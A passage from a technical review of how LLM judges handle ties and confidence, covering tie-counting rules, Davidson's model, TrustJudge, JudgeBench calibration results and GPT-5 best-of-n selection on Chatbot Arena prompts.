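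A draw may still mean that the two answers were equally good, but these results challenge the inference that the models are equally capable, since a weak model and a strong one can both answer an easy question. The evidence about queries is weaker than the evidence about ratings. The difficulty scores come from a single model, and easy queries are probably often objective too, so the two ratios may partly measure the same thing. The analysis also pools draws between two good answers with draws between two bad ones. If shared failure often caused draws, one would expect extra draws on the hardest queries too, but there was no significant excess.

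*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a much closer link between draws and model strength. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive Arena votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but 21.1% for closely matched models. Tie rates fell as the winning margin grew (a correlation of −0.575). Averaging over hundreds of votes makes a weak link easier to see, but it shouldn't make a nearly flat tie rate almost double. The two studies also report such different overall tie rates that they probably used different battles or counted different votes as ties. Until someone reconciles them, it seems safest to treat a draw as weak evidence that two models are equally good, and even weaker evidence on an easy question.

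### Four ways to count the same ties

Suppose model A has 45 wins, 35 losses and 20 ties against model B. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists the first three rules below as the standard ones. The fourth is a pessimistic check from *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*

| Treatment of a tie | Calculation | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win for each model | (45 + 10) / 100 | 55% |
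| Dropped | 45 / 80 | 56.25% |
| A full win for each model | (45 + 20) / (100 + 20) | 54.2% |
| Counted against A | 45 / 100 | 45% |

Counting ties as half-wins shrinks A's lead over 50% from 6.25 points to 5, because only 80% of the comparisons had a winner and 6.25 × 0.8 = 5. The standard error shrinks by the same factor, from about 5.5 points to 4.4, so the evidence that A is better stays the same. The lead is 1.1 standard errors either way and could easily be chance.

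The choice matters more when tie rates differ. Suppose model C has 12 wins, 8 losses and 80 ties against B. C's win rate is higher than A's if ties are dropped (60% to 56.25%) but lower if they count as half-wins (52% to 55%). Both calculations are valid, but the first measures how often a model wins when there is a winner, and the second measures its average result. A win rate is hard to interpret without the tie rate and the counting rule.

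### Davidson's model

A statistical model can treat ties as an outcome to predict. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena has used for its ratings. It gives each competitor a merit, π, and sets the chance that A beats B at π_A / (π_A + π_B), which leaves no room for ties. In 1970, Davidson added a third outcome, given here in the notation of *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026):

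- P(A wins) = π_A / D
- P(B wins) = π_B / D
- P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / D

D is the sum of the three numerators, π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B), so the probabilities add up to 1. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) explains that the tie parameter, ν, describes how prevalent ties are. When ν = 0, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. For two equally good competitors, the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν), which is one in three when ν = 1.

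The invented result of 45 wins, 35 losses and 20 ties fits the model exactly, with merits of 9 and 7 and ν at about 0.504. The square root of 9 × 7 is about 7.94, and multiplying it by 0.504 gives 4. D is then 9 + 7 + 4 = 20, so the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie are 9/20, 7/20 and 4/20. If A had ten times B's merit and ν stayed the same, the predicted tie rate would fall to about 13%.

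With only two models, ties don't affect the ratio of their merits, which equals the ratio of wins to losses. When several models share one ν, extra ties between two of them bring their merits closer together. If every pair has met equally often, Davidson's ranking is the same as one that awards two points for a win and one for a tie, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014).

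Rao and Kupper proposed an alternative in 1967 that is closer to the idea of a judge that can't tell which answer is better. It produces a tie whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that the ratio of wins to losses equals the ratio of the merits in Davidson's model but not in Rao and Kupper's. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes both models for ranking chatbots and notes that ties become more likely in both as the competitors get closer in merit.

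Tang and colleagues' results challenge that assumption, at least for Arena users. A single ν also can't represent the extra draws on easy questions, though one that varied with the query could. The more elaborate model isn't always better. In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, Davidson's model fitted worse than the simple counting rules, although its task was harder because it included predicting ties.

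### How readily judges return a tie

If the votes come from a judge model, ν depends on the judge as much as on the answers. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 returned a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn Arena battles, even though the tie label also covered pairs of poor answers. GPT-5 returned ties at a similar rate, 3.9%, in Landesberg's direct comparisons, whereas PRIMEAPE's annotators recorded ties on 13.8% of their overall-quality judgments. Other judges return ties much more often than humans do. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports tie rates on pairs of arguments of 14% to 18% for humans, but 63% to 74% for judges in some settings. Larger models returned fewer ties.

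Removing the tie option can reveal a preference the judge would otherwise not report. *GenArena* (2026) tested this on pairs of generated images where people had chosen a winner. With a tie option, the judge called nearly 40% of the pairs ties and picked the winner in 54.9%. Without one, it picked the winner in 83.9%. Assuming its other verdicts stayed the same, it chose correctly on about 29 of every 40 pairs it had previously called ties.

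The other 11 became wrong verdicts, and the share of pairs on which the judge chose the worse image rose from about 5% to 16%. A developer who sends ties to a human reviewer could be worse off as a result. These figures also exclude the pairs that people had called ties, which a judge without a tie option can't get right.

When two answers are nearly equal, forcing a judge to choose one instead of declaring a tie mostly produces noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini scored each answer in a pair separately, and the average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. The same judges still picked winners in direct comparisons, but where the scores were almost equal, the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated.

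### Ties that contradict each other

A judge may call answers X and Y a tie, and Y and Z a tie, but prefer X to Z. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that such contradictions were more common in their tests than circular preferences. Many of the ties arose because their baseline ran each comparison in both orders and recorded any disagreement as a tie.

Their main remedy uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to the three labels. It adds each label's probability over the two orders and picks the largest total. An invented example:

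| | A | B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| B shown first | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

This judge chose whichever answer came first, so the baseline would record a tie. TrustJudge returns B, because the judge preferred B when B came first slightly more strongly than it preferred A when A came first.

Wang and colleagues found that the share of five-answer sets with at least one contradiction fell from 24.33% to 6.01% for GPT-4o and from 15.22% to 4.40% for Llama-3.1-70B. Each set contains ten groups of three answers, and a set is counted if any of those groups has a contradiction, so the rate per group is much lower.

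Some of these contradictions are not mistakes. Suppose three essays deserve marks of 6.0, 6.4 and 6.8, and the judge can only detect differences of at least 0.5. It will call the first two a tie and the last two a tie, but prefer the third essay to the first. These verdicts contradict each other only if a tie means exact equality. Part of TrustJudge's improvement may therefore come simply from returning fewer ties.

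TrustJudge's accuracy with GPT-4o rose from 78.67% to 81.51%, but some gain was almost guaranteed here too. The measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the reference has a winner. An answer with the highest probability in both orders also has the highest total, so on pairs with a winner, TrustJudge keeps the baseline's correct verdicts and can turn some of its ties into correct ones.

In the example, B leads by only 0.10 out of a possible 2, which is a weak preference. TrustJudge has a tolerance setting that treats such close results as ties, and Wang and colleagues recommend a small positive value. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that position bias was a significant cause of contradictions but not the only one, so better handling of order won't remove them all.

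### Instructions that produce too many ties

Developers often tell judges to ignore features such as length or formatting. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested how such instructions affect ties, using citations and source labels as the features to ignore. When two answers had the same content but only one displayed citations, the correct verdict was a tie. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 instead chose the cited answer 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Stricter prompts led the judges to declare ties more often.

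The researchers wrote five increasingly strict prompts and also tried them on pairs of answers with a real difference. In 100 of these pairs, both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but the one with citations omitted or weakened a necessary step. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer, which had no citations, in 91 of the 100. With the fourth prompt, which put correctness first, Claude chose the complete answer in only 71.5% of its verdicts and DeepSeek in 79.0%. The rest were ties. Claude returned ties on 42 pairs and DeepSeek on 33, but people had also called a tie on only five of each judge's pairs.

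The fifth prompt required ties, and the rate fell to 15% or less for all three judges. Zhao and colleagues treat it as a stress test. The fourth is more like the instructions developers write. A judge that has to put correctness first could reasonably call two correct answers a tie, so the prompt seems more at fault than the judge.

Tests with obvious errors wouldn't have revealed this loss, because the judges still preferred a correct answer to a wrong one at least 93.0% of the time. The extra ties weren't always wrong, either. In another 100 pairs, one answer was only slightly more specific than the other. At least one annotator chose a tie for 96% of these pairs, and the judges chose a tie for 96% to 100% of them with the third and fourth prompts.

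To recover the lost differences, Zhao and colleagues split the task into two calls. The first reduces each answer to a record of its conclusion, reasoning and any missing support, leaving out the citations. The second compares the records. The five judges they tested this way, including two open models, chose the complete answer 96.5% to 100% of the time. The procedure costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call. The first call may also be doing much of the judging, because the record notes missing support.

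### When more than one verdict is reasonable

A tie label doesn't fit a comparison in which A is better on one reading of the criterion and B on another, because the two aren't equal on either reading. The original 1929 pair would be such a case if "quality" could mean either good writing or usefulness to the reader. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term rating indeterminacy for items where a rater may consider several ratings correct. A forced choice hides these cases. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

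An invented example shows how forced choices can lead a developer to the wrong judge. On six of ten pairs, people consider both A and B reasonable but pick A when they have to choose. On the other four, only B is reasonable. Judge X always returns A, and judge Y always returns B:

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that match the forced choice | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Verdicts that people consider reasonable | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

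X scores better than Y against the forced choices, although four of X's verdicts are indefensible and none of Y's are. Guerdan and colleagues found the same kind of problem in experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. The gap should be smaller where the criterion leaves less room for interpretation.

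An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), offers a less demanding remedy. It adds a "maybe" option to yes-or-no questions and tells raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. The equivalent for comparing two essays would be a label such as "depends on the reading", separate from the tie.

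## Judges that state a confidence score: JudgeBench and graded school answers

A judge that has to pick A or B on a close pair can still report low confidence, but this helps only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. Two studies tested this in detail, one on pairs of answers to difficult questions and the other on school answers that teachers or researchers had marked. Judges were overconfident in both, and the average calibration error was about twice as large on the difficult questions.

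### Pairs with one correct answer

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one that contains a mistake. To build the pairs, the researchers had GPT-4o answer hard questions with known answers several times each. They kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, then paired a right attempt with a wrong attempt at the same question. The pairs test knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and programming (42).

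Both answers come from the same model, so their style is similar, and the correct and incorrect ones have almost the same average length (562 and 561 tokens). A judge therefore gains little by rewarding polish or length and largely has to solve the problem. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions on its own and picked the right answer in 56.6% of the pairs. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 64.6% and 64.3%.

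Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should put following the instruction first, correctness second and style last. When a judge compares answers to "What is the capital of Spain?", "Barcelona" should rank above "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. JudgeBench concentrates on correctness, so a judge could do badly on it and still recognise that an essay is about the wrong crash.

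### Three measures of one judge's confidence

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues ran 14 judges on these pairs. A reply to their prompt looks like this, with the confidence on a scale from 0 to 100:

```
{
  "selected_output": "Output (b)",
  "confidence_score": 90,
  "explanation": "..."
}
```

The explanation comes last, so it can't inform the verdict or the confidence.

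Tian and colleagues compared the stated confidence with two alternatives:

- **Sampling agreement:** The judge receives the same prompt without the confidence field ten times, at a temperature of 0.7. The majority verdict counts, and its share of the ten runs is the confidence.
- **Token probability:** The confidence is the probability of the chosen label as a share of the two labels' combined probability.

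These are the expected calibration errors, in percentage points, for six of the judges. The accuracy is for the prompt that requests a confidence.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, sampling agreement | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.07 | 7.17 | 6.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 17.98 | 34.51 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.39 | 34.91 | 34.46 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.25 | 47.09 | 45.05 |
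| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 47.37 | 54.31 | 53.53 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.22 | 68.89 | 64.63 |

Stated confidence was often the least bad of the three confidence measures. It had a lower error than sampling agreement for nine of the 14 judges, and than token probability for six of the eight judges that had token probabilities.

The judges' average confidence suggests why. If a judge is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. (If it is sometimes underconfident, the sum is an upper limit.) For GPT-4o, the sum is about 89% for stated confidence, 97% for sampling agreement and 96% for token probability. For Claude Sonnet 4, it is about 82% for stated confidence and 99% for sampling agreement. Ten runs of these judges nearly always agreed, whether the verdict was right or wrong, while their stated confidence was somewhat lower and therefore closer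 to their accuracy.

A lower number doesn't require knowing which verdicts are wrong. A judge with GPT-4o's accuracy that wrote 89 every time would have a Brier score of 0.40, the same as GPT-4o's actual score. DeepSeek-R1 did much better. Its stated confidences gave a Brier score of 0.13, compared with 0.18 if it had stated its overall accuracy for every verdict.

DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated by sampling than by its stated confidence because sampling made it more accurate, not less confident. The majority answer from ten runs was right on 85.4% of the pairs, up from 76.9% for a single run, and this gain is larger than the drop in calibration error. Two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also became more accurate and better calibrated with sampling. A model that reasons at length can reason differently on each run, so its runs may disagree more on hard pairs. This can't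 fully explain the better calibration, since o3-mini and Qwen3-235B also reason and were slightly better calibrated by their stated confidence.

### How well GPT-4.1's confidence sorted its verdicts

An overconfident judge may still rank its verdicts well. Tian and colleagues reported accuracy for verdicts with extreme confidence, meaning within 5, 10 or 15 points of either end of the scale. Their tables give conflicting figures for several judges, but agree on GPT-4.1. Since its average confidence was around 90%, nearly all its extreme values must have been close to 100. Subtracting the bands from one another gives the following counts:

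| GPT-4.1's stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of the end of the scale | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 5 to 10 points away | 129 | 107 | 83% |
| 10 to 15 points away | 127 | 69 | 54% |
| Further away | 90 | 41 | 46% |

GPT-4.1 was right on 63% of the pairs overall. The top two rows contain 38% of the pairs, and it was right on 83% of those and about half of the rest. If all the extreme values were near 100, these four groups give an AUROC of about 0.68, so the stated confidence is somewhat informative about whether a verdict is right, despite its poor calibration.

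However, the useful differences in confidence fall within a narrow range. The small difference between a confidence of 88 and one of 93 separated verdicts near chance from verdicts that were mostly right. A developer who set the threshold at 80 to be cautious would let most of the errors through.

Mistral-Nemo did not sort its verdicts this way. It gave 311 of its 350 verdicts a confidence score within ten points of the end of the scale, and was right on 20% of those and 26% of the other 39.

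The narrow range of stated confidence also limits how much it adds when several judges vote. Tian and colleagues got 80.0% accuracy from a majority vote, and the same 80.0% when they weighted each vote by its stated confidence, presumably because a vote at 90 counts for barely more than one at 80. In their own method, another model reads all the verdicts, confidences and explanations before deciding. With Qwen3-235B as that model, the method reached 86.3% accuracy and an ECE of 6.42, but its performance depends heavily on the model used. GPT-4o in the same role overruled a correct majority on 112 pairs and reached only 49.7% accuracy.

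### Right once or right in both orders

Some of these accuracies are well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Mistral-Nemo scored 20% and GPT-4.1-nano 27%, so the scoring was probably stricter than a single choice.

JudgeBench's own scoring is stricter. Tan and colleagues run each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count the pair as wrong if the two verdicts disagree. Guessing then scores 25%, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%, although half its individual verdicts are right. A small Mistral model came close to this, choosing the first answer in 624 of 700 runs and scoring 7.4%.

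Tian and colleagues don't state which rule they used, but their results fit the strict one. Their prompt opens with almost the same words as JudgeBench's simplest prompt, with which GPT-4o scored 50.9% under the strict rule. They report between 49.7% and 50.9% for GPT-4o, depending on the method. Unreadable outputs or an unbalanced order of the answers could also push scores below chance, so the strict rule is a likely but not certain explanation.

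The rule matters for calibration because the judge is prompted for its confidence in one selection, but a pair counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. Suppose a judge writes 70 on every pair and 70% of its individual verdicts are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If it is right in both orders on only 50% of the pairs, its ECE under the strict rule is 20 points.

It is possible to put limits on this effect. As on LLMBar, one of the two verdicts in each flip is right. A judge that is right in both orders on 50% of pairs therefore has an accuracy on individual verdicts between 50%, if it is wrong both times on all the others, and 75%, if it flips on all of them. The same calculation for four of the judges gives:

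| Judge | Right in both orders | Highest possible accuracy on individual verdicts | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 82.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 81.6% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 74.9% | 89.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 60.1% | 94.5% |

Even on the most generous reading, GPT-4o was overconfident by 14 points on average and Mistral-Nemo by 34. Claude Sonnet 4 might not have been overconfident, since its ECE of 17.98 could come almost entirely from the scoring rule. However, that would require it to change its verdict on every pair it didn't get right both times, which is unlikely.

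Stated confidence still has an advantage over sampling for the first three judges in the table, because their sampling agreement averaged 97% to 99%, which was even further than their stated confidence from any accuracy they could have had. The study does not establish how overconfident the judges were.

The choice of pairs also puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage. All 350 come from questions that GPT-4o had already answered inconsistently, and it is likely to be confident and wrong on such questions. When Tan and colleagues built a set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on the original pairs to 44.8%, though the new pairs were somewhat harder for GPT-4o too.

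### JudgeBench with a different prompt

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) ran eight judges on 620 JudgeBench pairs, the combined size of the GPT-4o and Claude sets. Their prompts ask the judge to reason first, describe any uncertainty in words, and then give a verdict and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

All eight judges were right more than half the time, as expected if each verdict counts separately. Their stated confidences had calibration errors of 11 to 26 points. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had an accuracy of 64.4% and an ECE of 14.5 points. Tian and colleagues had measured an accuracy of 42.0% and an ECE of 47.4 points for a Llama model of the same size, although the two may be different versions.

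Those two calibration errors differ by 33 points, and the difference in accuracy accounts for 22 of them. The other 11 come from the stated confidence, which averaged at most 79% with the later prompt and about 89% with the earlier one. Reasoning before the verdict and being told to express doubt may both have helped. In a separate comparison of prompts, Radharapu and colleagues found that encouraging hedged reasoning improved calibration.

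Stated confidence had no general advantage over sampling in their test. Here are the calibration errors on JudgeBench, with ten samples and a majority vote as the alternative:

| Judge | Stated | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.171 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 |
| Llama Scout | 0.131 | 0.284 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.127 | 0.100 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.263 | 0.259 |
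| J1 Llama 70B | 0.155 | 0.182 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.113 | 0.105 |

The J1 models are versions that Meta researchers trained specifically as judges. Each method wins four times, and some of the margins are tiny. Agreement between repeated runs overstated confidence for the Llama judges and understated it for the prompted Qwen judge, so a developer can't assume that it errs in a particular direction.

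The stated confidence ranged from useless to moderately helpful for ranking verdicts. Its AUROC was 0.47 for Llama 8B, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.69 for both Qwen judges. GPT-4.1's AUROC of about 0.68 is near the top of that range.

### Yes-or-no marks for students' answers

In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) used seven open models to grade school answers. Each model received a question, a student's answer and one item from a marking rubric. It returned JSON with a yes or no for whether the answer met the item, and a confidence from 1 to 10.

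The answers came from three collections. RiceChem has 8,392 long answers to chemistry questions, SciEntsBank has 10,804 short science answers, and Beetle has 3,559 answers about electronics, averaging about ten words. The reference labels are human marks. Each verdict covers one answer, so there is no order to swap and no strict rule about contradictions.

The researchers compared the stated confidence with agreement among five runs and with the probability of the yes or no token. These are averages over the three collections, where the small models have 4 to 20 billion parameters and the large ones 70 to 120 billion:

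| Measure | Stated | Sampling agreement | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all seven models | 0.166 | 0.229 | 0.235 |
| ECE, small models | 0.197 | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| ECE, large models | 0.142 | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| Brier score, all seven models | 0.223 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
| AUROC, small models | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| AUROC, large models | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE for both groups of models on all three collections. Part of the lead comes from how the researchers converted the ratings. They subtracted 1 and divided by 9, which turns a 9 into 0.89 and an 8 into 0.78. Lowering an overconfident judge's confidence by a point or two reduces its error, but not by enough to explain a lead of six points.

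For the large models, token probability was the worst calibrated measure, but it ranked their verdicts slightly better than stated confidence did.

None of the three measures ranked verdicts well. On every collection, the large models' stated confidence had a worse average Brier score than a baseline that used their overall accuracy as the confidence for every verdict. On SciEntsBank, for instance, the stated confidence scored 0.183, while the baseline would have scored at most 0.170. Only GPT-OSS-120B, the best-calibrated judge, did slightly better than the baseline, on two of the three collections. Its average ECE was 0.100 and hardly varied between low, medium and high reasoning effort.

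Confidence also clustered near the top of the scale. Of all stated and token-based values, 86% were above 0.8 and under 1% were below 0.2. In the sampling test, all five runs agreed on 89.5% of the verdicts, and four of five agreed on another 6.1%. Average agreement was therefore about 97%, while accuracy was about 74%. This 23-point difference is nearly all of that method's calibration error.

This clustering limits how many verdicts can be accepted automatically. Suppose a school tolerates errors in 10% of the verdicts it accepts. Using the large models' stated confidence, it could accept on average 31% of verdicts on SciEntsBank, 17% on Beetle and 4% on RiceChem. Using sampling agreement, it could accept less than 1% on any collection. Most verdicts are unanimous, and more than 10% of those are wrong. Because unanimity is the highest possible level of agreement, no stricter threshold can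 select a safer group.

With errors limited to 5%, the best result was from Llama-3.3-70B, which could grade 19.5% of SciEntsBank, so a teacher would still have to check at least four answers in five. Good calibration didn't guarantee a larger share: GPT-OSS-120B was well calibrated, but with a 10% limit it could grade only about 20% of SciEntsBank, less than the average for large models.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, ran a similar test with GPT-OSS-20B on 4,562 SciEntsBank answers. The judge agreed with the human marks 70.4% of the time. Stated confidence and sampling agreement ranked its verdicts moderately well, while token probability did worst. The researchers computed that probability without the model's reasoning, which may have made it perform worse. Stated confidence was again too high, mainly in the middle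 of the scale.

They then trained a classifier to combine the three measures with the length of the student's answer and how much human marks varied among similar answers. After they set aside the 40% of verdicts the classifier rated least reliable, accuracy on the rest was about 90%. This is much better than stated confidence alone achieves, but the classifier needed human marks for a tenth of the answers.

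### The same confidence on easy and hard sets

The average ECE for stated confidence was 0.166 on the school answers and 0.328 across the 14 judges on JudgeBench. Differences between the tasks could explain this gap. Checking whether a student mentioned a point is easier than finding a subtle error in a solution to a competition problem. JudgeBench also excludes questions that GPT-4o always got right, and probably requires judges to give the same verdict when the two answers are swapped.

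All these differences lower accuracy on JudgeBench, and the lower accuracy alone is enough to account for the gap in ECE. The judges averaged 55% accuracy on JudgeBench and 74% on the school answers, a difference of 19 points, while ECE differed by 16 points.

Llama-3.3-70B shows this most clearly because it took part in both studies:

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE in points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
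| JudgeBench | 42.0% | 47.4 | 89.4 |
| RiceChem | 72.4% | 16.6 | 89.0 |
| Beetle | 73.3% | 16.9 | 90.2 |
| SciEntsBank | 79.0% | 11.7 | 90.7 |

The sum is the average stated confidence, or an upper limit on it. It stays within two points of 90 while accuracy nearly doubles. The prompts and scales also differed, with one scale running from 0 to 100 and the other from 1 to 10. Llama-3.3-70B's stated confidence apparently averaged about 90% on every test, so its calibration error mostly reflected how hard the test was.

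The results of Radharapu and colleagues fit this explanation. They used both JudgeBench and RewardBench, an easier collection of comparisons. The 8-billion-parameter J1 judge had an ECE of 0.263 on JudgeBench and 0.007 on RewardBench, so it looks badly calibrated on the first and almost perfectly calibrated on the second. Its average confidence was at most 81% on JudgeBench and about 84% on RewardBench, while its accuracy rose from 55% to 84%. The researchers warn that an overconfident judge can appear well calibrated on an easy set.

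A correction learned on one task can therefore make calibration worse on another. Lowering this judge's confidence by 26 points would correct it on JudgeBench but leave it badly underconfident on RewardBench. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested whether such corrections transfer between tasks. A developer can make a first check for this problem by comparing the judge's average confidence on an easy labelled set and a hard one. If the averages are nearly equal, the stated confidence isn't tracking difficulty, no matter how low the ECE is on either set.

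The reference labels also affect the calibration error. JudgeBench's labels come from known answers, whereas human markers make mistakes and disagree about borderline answers. If 5% of the marks were wrong, a perfect judge that always stated 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.05. People disagree more often about a criterion like overall quality, so the labels could account for more of the measured overconfidence there.

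### Newer judges

In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges assessed one text at a time and returned true or false for a criterion, with a confidence from 0 to 100. The tests covered whether texts were factually consistent with their sources, as well as more subjective qualities such as coherence and relevance.

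Hsiao added a warning and an instruction to an ordinary prompt. The warning begins "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations", and the instruction requires the judge to argue for "true", then for "false", and then decide. On 2,700 checks of factual accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4.5, calibration error fell from 8.9% to 3.8%. With the extended prompt, the judge also used more of the confidence scale.

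Models from before 2025 and some from early 2025 lost accuracy with these additions, while newer ones kept nearly all of theirs. But the warning doesn't change with the judge's record, so it could make a judge underconfident on a task where it is usually right. The comparisons of easy and hard sets suggest testing for underconfidence before adopting the warning.

Hsiao also compared stated confidence with scores from token probabilities, using experts' ratings of 1,700 summaries. The experts agreed well about whether a summary was faithful to its source (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), less about coherence (0.55), and least about relevance (0.40). Relevance meant including the important content and leaving out digressions, which is harder to judge than whether an essay is about the right crash. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the match with the experts'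 ratings fell less on the subjective criteria for stated confidence than for token-based scores. Stated confidence had no such advantage with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

This comparison was possible only with the GPT models, because Claude has never returned token probabilities and Gemini 3.1 Pro no longer does. Many developers can therefore either use a stated confidence or pay for repeated runs.

Hsiao excluded pairwise judging and questions with checkable answers, so these results don't show how the newer models would do on JudgeBench. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) had 15 frontier models answer 200 questions and state their confidence in their own answers. Newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, though larger models and more reasoning effort generally helped.

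## GPT-5 comparing Chatbot Arena answers: ties and three measures of confidence

Hsiao's tests of newer judges did not include pairwise comparisons. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare answers to ordinary user requests and tried several ways of measuring a judge's confidence. The task was best-of-n selection, in which a developer generates several answers to one prompt and shows the user the one the judge prefers.

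The data are 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with five answers each. Two answers come from Llama-3.3-70B with the same system prompt, so they differ only by chance. A third comes from the same model with a different system prompt, and a fourth from the larger Llama-405B. The fifth is deliberately bad, and Landesberg leaves it out of the main analysis, so the judge chooses among four decent answers.

Each answer came with a stored reference score between 0 and 1, which Landesberg took as given. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same dataset, with 5,000 Arena prompts and the same five sources of answers. Its reference scores were GPT-5's ratings from 0 to 100, not the votes of Arena users. If the stored scores come from these ratings, the "best" answer is the one GPT-5 rated highest, and a judge does well by agreeing with GPT-5.

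### How much of the possible gain a judge captures

Landesberg's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captures:

recovery = (judge's average − random average) / (best possible average − random average)

Each average is the mean reference score of the chosen answers. Suppose four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice scores 0.7425 on average, and a perfect one scores 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same score, the program has to choose at random and recovery is 0%. If the judge ties only the first two for the top score, a random choice between them scores 0.80 on average, and recovery is 0.0575 / 0.1575, or about 37%.

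When the judge scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among four. Yet its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, a level many developers would consider acceptable.

The correlation was misleading because most of the variation was between prompts (74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the reference scores). Some prompts had better answers than others, and the judge's scores often reflected this, but that doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was 0.27. Including the deliberately bad answers raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the decent ones.

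### Answers that tie on scores but not side by side

The judge used only about 20 different scores. It gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores in 66.5% of cases, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the final choice was partly random.

Landesberg then compared the separate scores for 7,000 pairs of answers with GPT-5's side-by-side judgment of each pair. The comparison prompt allowed a tie only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable".

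| Method | Ties | Agreement when both have a winner | Agreement with ties counted as half right | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer ties. If the scores had been as accurate on the tied pairs as on the others, their overall agreement would have risen by 15 of the 20 points, to about 75%. On 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the reference had a winner. Direct comparison chose a winner in 97.9% of these cases and was right 78.5% of the time.

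A judge can give two answers the same score and still choose correctly between them, because scoring and choosing need different information. Suppose a judge tends to write 85 for any good answer. Two answers that deserve 83 and 87 will both get 85, since each prompt contains only one answer and nothing to compare it with. When the judge sees them side by side, it may notice that one omits a useful step, and it can then pick the better answer without estimating how much better it is.

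The number of available values matters less than how the judge uses them. In Landesberg's simulation, reducing a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. If a judge used 20 levels equally often and at random, two scores would match 5% of the time. Two-thirds of the real pairs matched, so the scores for each prompt must have been bunched. A finer scale, such as 0 to 1,000, wouldn't necessarily help.

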